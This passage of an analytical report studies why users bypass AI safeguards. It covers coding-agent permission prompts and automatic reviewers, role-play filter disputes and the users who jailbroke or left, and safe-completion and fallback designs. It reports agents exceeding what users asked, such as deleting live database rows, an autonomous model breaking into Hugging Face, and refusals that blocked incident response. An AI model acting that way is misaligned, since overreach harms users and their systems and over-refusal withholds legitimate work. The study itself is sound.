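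Public complaints probably understate how much speed and cost matter, because a developer who leaves out a filter to save half a second has no reason to post about it. A provider could test this by making an optional filter free and almost instant for a random half of its developers, then comparing how many in each half switched it off. If the numbers were nearly the same, that would mean speed and cost matter little.

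Delay matters more for agents, because it adds up over a long task. A filter that takes half a second per step adds 100 seconds to a 200-step job, and more if the agent has to repeat steps that the filter blocked. A permission prompt can cause a much longer delay if the user is away when it appears.

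## Approval prompts in coding agents

Permission prompts are easier to study than jailbreaking a chatbot or running an uncensored model at home, because the company that makes a coding agent can see how users answer its prompts, while nobody can count the people who do the other two. The prompts mainly protect the users themselves, but figures Anthropic published in August 2026 show that most Claude Code users had at some point told the program to stop asking about something.

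### What a prompt asks

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows a typical prompt, which appears when Claude tries to run a project's tests. The prompt gives a short description and the exact command, then offers four answers: yes, yes without asking again about similar commands, yes with a switch to automatic checking, and no. If the user picks the second answer for a command, Claude Code saves that permission permanently for the project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

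Users can also choose a mode that allows file edits but still asks about most other commands, or bypass the prompts almost entirely. Even in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code enforces any rule that forbids an action outright, and by default it still asks before certain drastic deletions. Removing the prompts takes hardly any effort, since one of the answers on the prompt itself turns some of them off.

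### How many users skip the prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it gave in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). But when Claude proposes a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. Anthropic concludes that many people approve the prompts by reflex.

The approval rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Most of what an agent does is harmless, so someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approves about 99% of the actions it examines, and boredom can't explain a program's approvals. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because a user may reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted.

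Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided approval prompts by either bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

The 62% figure combines very different acts, from letting Claude Code run the tests without asking, which is a sensible exception, to using bypass mode, which gives up nearly all the protection. The 25% figure is a better measure of removal, but it counts sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. It may also include sessions in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers bypass mode appropriate.

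Saved rules can remove almost as much protection as bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Anthropic says 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't say clearly whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of those with a rule, about 24% of all users have such a broad rule, not 48%.

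An outside count by the security company UpGuard (2026) also found many broad rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub projects. Of these files, 14.5% let Claude run any Python program and 22.2% let it delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. Most developers keep these files private, so the sample is unusual, and each file covers one project rather than all of a developer's work. UpGuard also points out that Claude Code itself offers to save rules, some of them broad, so some of these developers had only accepted the product's suggestion.

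Experienced users skip more prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, which may be justified or may resemble the overconfidence of the German machine operators. The rise could also occur because impatient people use the agent more.

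### Why they skip them

People turn off permission prompts mainly because the prompts cause delay. False refusals can't explain it, because a permission prompt doesn't refuse anything. The software developer Simon Willison told a meetup of Claude Code enthusiasts that Claude Code without the prompts felt like "a completely different product". The written version of his talk, *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025), describes how he gave the agent a difficult installation job and had breakfast while it worked. It finished in 40 minutes and needed three more instructions from him.

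In the same talk, Willison also warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. He advised people to skip approval prompts only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage.

Independent researchers heard similar complaints. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee said the prompts defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

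People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who are careless is probably higher than reported. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

The prompts also give people too little information. Most prompts in commercial agents show only a one-line command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command that runs a script may look routine whatever the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do to the files.

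Every report in that collection describes something going wrong, so the collection can't show how risky it is to skip the prompts. It does suggest that reading them is often a poor use of time. Someone who can't tell from a prompt whether the command is safe loses little by not reading it. Herley made a similar argument about certificate warnings.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic directly tested whether people notice danger in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

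The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed, so asking them to approve whatever it let through would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that the compliance budget theory would predict. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline could reflect a difference in which testers were measured, since people who click fastest reach their fiftieth prompt soonest.

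The 13.6% probably underestimates how often developers protect their own work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose and could reasonably have assumed that nothing mattered. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. It also isn't clear how well the testers understood shell commands, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart that Willison reproduced.

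Even so, the early figure of 17% is low for people who were not yet worn out. Inattention from the start or trouble understanding the commands must explain much of the result.

An independent experiment had a similar result. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. According to Salerno and colleagues, people explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped. Yan also let some participants write standing rules. Most of these rules required the agent to ask, and this group blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on an automatic reviewer. People apparently wanted to make the decisions themselves, but then approved what the agent asked to do.

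### Replacing the prompts with an automatic check

Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, compares what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. It doesn't check actions that can do little damage, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders the flagged actions. In Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%.

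When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job without interrupting the user, and it may ask for permission if it can't find one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking about each action. Auto mode also sets aside saved rules broad enough to allow almost any command, so users who had given up most of their protection get some of it back without changing their settings.

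Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. According to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a Taiwanese tutorial (timwei, 2026), it became the default in August for only some subscription plans, and an update on 25 September extended the default to every plan. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex, and so has Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. Gomes and McPeak describe Cursor's version, which is now the default for new users, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The Claude Code figure for interruptions comes from Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

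| Agent | What the check blocks | Effect on interruptions | Dangerous actions caught in the company's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.4% of harmless actions | Agent works nine times longer between them | 83% of 52 real cases; 89% of the commands shown to testers |
| Codex | About 1% of actions it reviews | About 200 times fewer stops for approval | 90.3% of artificial cases |
| Cursor | About 4% of actions it reviews | About 7% of chats have at least one | No figure published |

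The companies measured different things, so the table can't show which check is best. But all three concluded that constant prompts make people careless. Trębacz and colleagues add that frustration with the prompts led Codex users to switch to full access or write overly broad rules. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that begins with "python".

None of these figures shows whether automatic checks make people less likely to remove safeguards. Anthropic's telemetry predates the August change, and the obvious test would be whether the share of sessions started in bypass mode has fallen from 25% since then.

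### How much safer the check is

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who turned on auto mode early may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

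A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs shows little about how much auto mode protects Claude models, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models in bypass mode. The test is more informative about the automatic reviewer in Codex. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer.

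The checks miss some dangerous actions. In the March test, Anthropic's check missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who skipped all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn against treating OpenAI's reviewer as a guarantee.

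Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell the agents and benefit when people use them for longer jobs. Willison accepted that automatic checks work better than constant approvals, but he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's check let through and asked for more independent confirmation. He still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

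Some careful users resent the change. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user who had chosen a stricter setting objected that approving a single command could also switch them to automatic review, because the box for it was ticked in advance. Cursor's representative agreed that this didn't make consent clear enough. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, another representative defended the suggestion to switch as safer for most people, who click "Run" without thinking, but accepted that the user complaining wasn't one of them.

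Damage from a skipped prompt can extend beyond the user's own files. Auto mode once stopped an agent at Anthropic from shutting down hundreds of processors that were training models. In UpGuard's sample, 19.7% of the settings files let Claude send code to a shared repository without asking, which could pass a mistake or an attacker's code on to other people.

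## What users did when companies changed the limits on role-play

When a company suddenly changes a safeguard, researchers can compare what its users did before and after. They call this a natural experiment because nobody planned the change as research. Role-play suits this comparison because it is popular and much of it is lawful content that providers and users disagree about. It made up about half of the tokens that open-weight models handled on OpenRouter. Users protested when AI Dungeon, Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT restricted what they could do, but they were usually angry about several things, and hardly anyone measured where users went afterward.

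### AI Dungeon, April 2021

AI Dungeon is a game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. The start-up Latitude launched it in December 2019 and began using OpenAI's GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI made most customers filter out sexual content, hate speech and profanity, but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Players could write almost anything, and many wrote erotica.

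In spring 2021 OpenAI told Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children, and asked for immediate action. (According to Latitude's account, *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude learned of the stories and contacted OpenAI.) Latitude agreed that the game should block such stories. But it had to choose between building a filter in a hurry and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex in general and the fantasy violence common in adventure games.

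Latitude built its own filter and switched it on on 26 April without telling players. The filter reacted to the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that it also stopped a player who was writing as a mother from having her character hug her children goodbye before work. These were plainly false refusals, since Latitude didn't want to ban either.

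Latitude also said that staff would check flagged stories, including private ones, and might read a player's other stories if the flag looked correct. Around the same time, a player revealed a security flaw that had left every story open to outsiders. He analysed 188,000 of them and found that 31% contained words suggesting explicit sex. Many players therefore had stories they wouldn't want an employee or a stranger to read.

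The first version of the system banned people automatically, so some players lost their accounts by mistake. Others lost theirs over text the model had written. Latitude later admitted that its own training data contained unsafe material, and said OpenAI's did too. As a result, the game could produce a forbidden scene the player hadn't asked for.

The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks, according to the magazine Utah Business. Players were deliberately driving the rating down, so it reflects the anger of those who took part more than the opinion of the average player. The magazine also reported that the Discord server of a new rival, NovelAI, grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before there was a product to try. CoreWeave, which supplied NovelAI's computing, later reported that NovelAI had 40,000 registered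 users and more than 10,000 subscribers.

Of the four cases, this one has the best evidence that people left. AI Dungeon had over 20,000 players a day, so 6,000 is a large number, although joining a chat server takes one click. NovelAI also let newcomers load and continue their old stories. But CoreWeave doesn't report how many of the 40,000 came from AI Dungeon, and it had a commercial interest in its customer's success.

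NovelAI ran on open models from EleutherAI that nobody had trained to refuse, so its customers escaped a filter without using a model with its safeguards removed. Other players may have moved to models on their own computers. KoboldAI, a program for writing with local or remote models, can import AI Dungeon adventures, so its developers evidently expected some players to switch.

In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff read private stories. It also agreed with OpenAI that requests flagged by OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of being blocked, according to Techdirt. Under the policy in AI Dungeon's guidebook, Latitude never moderates unpublished single-player stories, but it still stops the model from writing anything that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several possible replies, so the player can get another if the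 filter rejects one.

Latitude says players now rarely have trouble with its filters. If so, the company kept the rule that started the dispute but dropped most of what people had complained about. But the players who objected most may have left.

### Replika, February 2023

Replika is an app that lets users talk to an artificial companion as a friend, mentor or spouse. It had 2 million users, including 250,000 paying subscribers, according to company figures in the Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). For $69.99 a year, subscribers could make the companion a romantic partner. At the start of February 2023, the companions began to turn down erotic role-play, for example by suggesting they do something both sides were comfortable with.

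Accounts differ on why Replika changed its limits on role-play. On 2 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treats the change as a response to that order. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Reuters that the change had nothing to do with the order and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. She also said Replika had never promised adult content. Replika's former head of AI said the company had emphasized such content after finding that it sold subscriptions.

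De Freitas and colleagues collected all 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used language models to classify their tone.

| Posts on Replika forums | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a mental health concern | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
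| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022, so the season doesn't explain the change. Users didn't react this way to every update, either, since the negative share fell after Replika added a new feature that June.

The tone labels are less precise than they look in the table. When the researchers read 100 of the posts labelled as sad, 65 expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. Some of the posts labelled as joyful joked about the companion's new manner or shared ways around the filter. So some users tried to get past the new limit, but the researchers didn't count how many.

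The posts can't show how many people cancelled. Even if each of the 321 mentions of a refund came from a different subscriber, they would account for 0.13% of the 250,000 subscribers. The number of cancellations could be far higher, because most people who cancel don't post about it on Reddit.

Sex was only part of what users missed. One man told Reuters it felt as if the company had "lobotomized" his Replika, and that the person he knew was gone. De Freitas and colleagues tested this kind of loss in an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Some imagined that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested in deep conversation, with no mention of sex. They rated how much they would mourn at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for people who imagined that nothing had changed. The rating for a cold companion fell to 39 if the company let users switch back.

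In another experiment, people were upset even by an improvement. Those who imagined that their companion could now love more than 600 other users at once scored 40 for mourning, compared with 14 when nothing had changed. Participants only imagined these losses, and people can be poor at predicting their feelings, but the results suggest that any change that made the companion seem like someone else would have upset many Replika users.

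On 24 March Kuyda restored the old version for anyone who had joined before 1 February. Tong reports in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* that Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who considered himself married to his Replika, switched the old version back on at three in the morning. People who joined later didn't get the option. Comparing the two groups could have helped separate attachment from the demand for erotica, because the later users had the same limit but had never used a companion without it. Replika has the data for this comparison, though people who joined after the publicity may have wanted something different from the app.

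### Character.AI's filter

Character.AI lets people talk to characters made by other users. It has filtered sexual content for most of its history, so it doesn't offer a clear comparison of how users behaved before and after a change. Tong reported in March 2023 that the company had recently removed pornographic content. A spokesperson replied that the company had never supported such content. Both may be right, since a model can write content its maker never meant to allow.

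The petition *Make Character.AI Filter free!*, started on 25 January 2023, called the filter too restrictive and has 2,155 signatures. Another petition, for a switch to let users turn off the filter, passed 20,000 signatures in three months, according to PiunikaWeb. The Decoder reports that one protester went to the Palo Alto home of a founder, Noam Shazeer, with the message "Free the waifus" ("waifu" is a term for a female anime character). The company answered that it would never support pornography.

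Meanwhile the site grew from under 10,000 visits a month to 65 million in January 2023. Many people evidently either didn't mind the filter or minded it less than they liked the characters. Some users who could have left stayed and jailbroke the service instead, and PiunikaWeb describes a forum devoted to getting characters to write sexual scenes.

Character.ai later punished some jailbreak attempts. According to a petition called *Remove the "Timeout" Feature on Character.ai*, setting off the filter once could lock a person out for 24 hours. Lockouts make jailbreaking take more effort, but they also mean that someone whose message was blocked by mistake could lose access for a day.

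In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). More recently, 404 Media described another revolt among Character.AI's users. This one is nearly useless as an experiment, because the company had introduced new filters, age checks, adverts and usage limits, and had replaced several popular models, all at around the same time. One user called the new model "lobotomized", the same word the Replika user had used, but complained that characters narrated the action and seldom joined in the dialogue, which has little to do with safety.

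### ChatGPT, September 2025 onwards

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending emotionally sensitive messages in ChatGPT to a more cautious model, even when the user had chosen a different one. A few weeks earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company. Many who objected to the change were attached to GPT-4o, an older, warmer model, and complained that they were paying for one model and getting another without notice. OpenAI replied that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. Some subscribers were furious, but their protests were largely on social media and don't show how many cancelled.

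In mid-October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would loosen ChatGPT's limits. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*.

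OpenAI twice delayed ChatGPT's adult mode, which would have allowed erotica, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The objectors feared unhealthy attachment and the exposure of children to sexual content, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. OpenAI told reporters that it was concentrating on other products and wanted research on the effects of explicit chats before deciding. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and people who asked ChatGPT for erotica still ran into its limits.

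The cancellation also cost researchers a chance to compare downloads of uncensored role-play models before and after ChatGPT relaxed its limits.

### What people were angry about

The demand for sexual content is clearest at Character.AI, where users petitioned for it directly. People who mainly want erotica can switch services most easily, since any permissive one will do.

Users attached to a particular character have a much harder choice. An uncensored model may write whatever Butterworth asks for, but it isn't the companion he called Lily Rose. The most attached users could therefore be the most distressed and the least likely to leave. Attachment may also explain why NovelAI invited people to bring their old stories with them.

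Privacy seems to have mattered to AI Dungeon players at least as much as the blocked content. One player, who had used the game to work through their own experience of childhood sexual abuse, compared staff reviews of stories to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom". A more accurate filter would not have satisfied this player while staff could still read the stories. A model running on the player's own computer would have, and it might not have needed its safeguards removed.

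In all of these disputes, users were angry that companies changed the limits without notice, as psychological reactance would predict. A member of AI Dungeon's Discord server accepted that almost everyone might agree with a ban on underage content, but was reluctant to invest in a product whose rules could keep expanding. Latitude later regretted how it had communicated. No company has made the same change both with and without a warning, so we can't tell how much of the anger a warning would have prevented.

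### Where the users went

AI Dungeon and Replika changed their limits before the first widely used uncensored models appeared. Most of their users couldn't have downloaded one, so these cases probably understate what people would do now that removing safeguards takes little effort.

In the later cases people did have that choice, but nobody has tracked what they did. One petition, *Make Character AI's NSFW Filter Optional*, which has one signature, claims that people have begun to use a rival called Janitor AI. The number of new uncensored models jumped about two months after OpenAI's rerouting began, but Heretic came out in the same month as the jump and is a much more likely cause.

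The companies know how many subscribers cancelled in the weeks after each change. They could publish those numbers without revealing anything about individuals, though the numbers wouldn't show where the subscribers went.

### What an adults-only option would solve

Companies had serious reasons for these limits, and only some of them concern the user's age.

Sexual content involving children is the clearest case for a limit that applies to everyone. Age checks do not stop adults from asking for it. Many of the angry AI Dungeon players accepted this rule and objected only to how Latitude enforced it. OpenAI continues to work on the problem separately. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026), it released a tool for detecting such material.

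An adults-only option answers the worry about children seeing sexual content if the company can tell who is a child. Luka, the company behind Replika, couldn't. Italy's regulator, Garante privacy, fined Luka €5 million in 2025. According to the regulator's announcement, *AI*, the app had no age checks in February 2023, although Luka claimed to exclude minors. The regulator found that the checks Luka had added since then were deficient.

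OpenAI has also tried to sort users by age. In August 2026 it began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT without romantic language or implied feelings, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Less than two months later, the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that this version's promised protections weren't working as described, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Identifying teenagers correctly is not enough if the protections they are then given fail.

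Age checks give users a new reason to leave. A petition called *Revert character ai's age verification policy* calls for the checks to be voluntary. People who left AI Dungeon because staff might read their erotica are unlikely to want to show identification in order to write it.

Adults are also at risk of self-harm, and a company can't tell from proof of age whether a user is in crisis. Altman's promise of erotica for adults therefore did not remove the reason he had given for ChatGPT's restrictions. OpenAI would still need some way to recognise distress, and any such system will sometimes mistake a sad story for the user's own distress.

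An adults-only option may even make dependence worse, because it would let adults form closer attachments. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Replika forums and found that they felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. People who answer surveys on fan forums are probably more attached than most users. The same paper cites an experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and another study in which some users reported fewer suicidal thoughts. A strong attachment can be good for a lonely person, but that can end when the company changes the companion.

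The timing of a limit therefore matters for safety. If Replika had banned erotic role-play from the start, subscribers might have complained about a missing feature. By February 2023, some of them thought of themselves as married to their chatbots, and the change distressed some of the emotionally vulnerable people Italy's regulator wanted to protect. Kuyda's compromise exempted existing users from the limit and kept it for new ones, but this left the most attached people with the version that worried the regulator.

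## Designing safeguards that people keep

An adults-only mode can satisfy people who want erotica, but it doesn't help a security tester whose work looks like an attack. Providers have tried other designs for other complaints. No company has published a test of whether any of these designs reduces the number of people who remove safeguards, so most of the evidence is about safety scores, block rates and who qualifies for access.

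### Answering as far as is safe

A model that can only answer or refuse has to guess what the user intends, which can go badly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to o3, an older OpenAI model, for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused without giving a reason when it sounded slightly more suspicious.

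OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to consider how much harm its reply could do, and to rely less on guessing the user's intent. The model learned to choose between a full answer, a safe completion that stays general and leaves out operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During training, other models scored each reply for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and the reward was

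r = h × s

Suppose someone asks how car thieves usually work. Step-by-step instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. These scores are invented, but OpenAI's policy does allow such an overview. A refusal can also get a good reward if it offers something useful.

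OpenAI changed its rules as well as its training. The old policy required the model to refuse any request that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the reply would make harm materially easier. Some disputed refusals disappeared because OpenAI changed its mind about what to allow. The model still refuses people who say they want to hurt someone, even if they ask only for general information.

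To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues made two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they had it. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged pairs of replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Replies judged more helpful than the rival's |
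|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Small model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (trained to refuse) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (trained on safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5's unsafe replies were also milder. On biology, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results are weaker evidence about keeping honest users than they seem. AI graders scored the two small models' helpfulness on a four-point scale, and the largest gain, more than a point, was on malicious requests. The gains on benign and ambiguous requests were small. A flat refusal scored 1 and safety advice scored 2, so much of the improvement may come from better-written refusals to people who shouldn't get an answer anyway.

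A vague answer can also mislead someone who doesn't notice what is missing, which may be why partial answers did so well in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. A model can prevent this by saying what it has left out. When GPT-5 got the pyrotechnics question, it said which details it was withholding, pointed to the professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which the model refuses the same requests but gives more explanatory and constructive refusals.

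Neither approach helps a penetration tester who needs a working attack, because the operational detail is the whole point of the request.

### Passing requests to a weaker model

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, any request its filters flagged went to a weaker fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers. The fallback adds little danger, since anyone could have asked Opus 4.8 the same question directly. It also gives honest users a decent answer, which lowers both the burden of the interruption (I) and the value of what the safeguard withholds (V).

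Anthropic's next release gives a rough idea of how much users lose. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. During the test, Opus 4.8 finished the tasks that Fable's cybersecurity filter flagged. The stricter safeguards seem to have prevented about one success in twelve, though chance may account for some of the gap. Someone who works on flagged subjects all day would lose far more.

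Users reacted worst to a limit that was hidden and had no fallback. It applied to help with developing advanced AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch documentation, which lists changes to the user's prompt and to the model itself as possible ways to make that help less effective. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers called this "secret sabotage".

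A hidden limit is worse than a refusal in that a user who gets a deliberately poor answer can't tell whether the fault lies with the model, the question or the policy, and has reason to doubt the good answers too. If users know that a weaker model wrote the answer, they can look for a better one.

Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback, which ended the deception but kept the disputed restriction. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought dropping the restriction altogether would be much better.

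Some of the rules have since changed. Anthropic says that people using Fable 5.1 in Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. It describes this as a reduction in false positives, but part of it comes from a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's policy had blocked. Those earlier blocks were disputed refusals, and Anthropic resolved the dispute by allowing the searches. It doesn't say how much of the 60% came from greater accuracy.

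For some professionals, a fallback is still as bad as a refusal. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because work on viruses, toxins and molecular design still went to a weaker model. The fallback model will also keep improving and will eventually need strict filters itself. Opus 5, which took over the biology requests, already has some.

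### Verified access for professionals

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. To find out what it had done, the company's staff wanted AI models to read more than 17,000 logged events, including real attack commands. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines and finished in hours what usually takes days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

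According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the attacker was an OpenAI model under test. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter about the case in a newsletter, argues that excessive guardrails hindered the closed models while an open one helped the defence. Hugging Face, however, said the episode was no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It doesn't mention altering GLM-5.2, so it seems to have switched to a more permissive model without removing any safeguards.

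Verified access relaxes some safeguards for people who show who they are and what work they do. It is meant to keep defenders from having to leave.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Daybreak Blue: much the same work |
| Organisations only | Red Team Access: penetration testing and exploit development, up to 75 users. Specialized Access: testing systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | Daybreak Red: advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research |
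| What individuals need | A paid plan, government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie | A paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |

Hugging Face's work would fall under Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days. That is quick for a routine application but slow for a company under attack, so the scheme mostly helps people who enrolled before an attack. Hugging Face did not say which providers had blocked it or whether its staff had verified access with any of them.

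The people excluded from access programs are often those with the strongest reason to look elsewhere. A self-employed penetration tester who applies to Anthropic as an individual can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access, but it needs a recognised accreditation, recent credit for finding a flaw, or both a year's registration and at least two certified testers on staff. Firms also need separate approval to use the access for clients.

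OpenAI excludes people under 18 and people in some regions, and its support staff can't overturn or explain a failed identity check. Even approved individuals get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the company's newest models, because only organisations with Daybreak Red get fewer refusals on that model.

Access is even more restricted in biology. Anthropic developed its access programme for life scientists with the US government, and when Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations could use it. A biologist at a respectable laboratory in Nairobi had no equivalent way to get access at that point.

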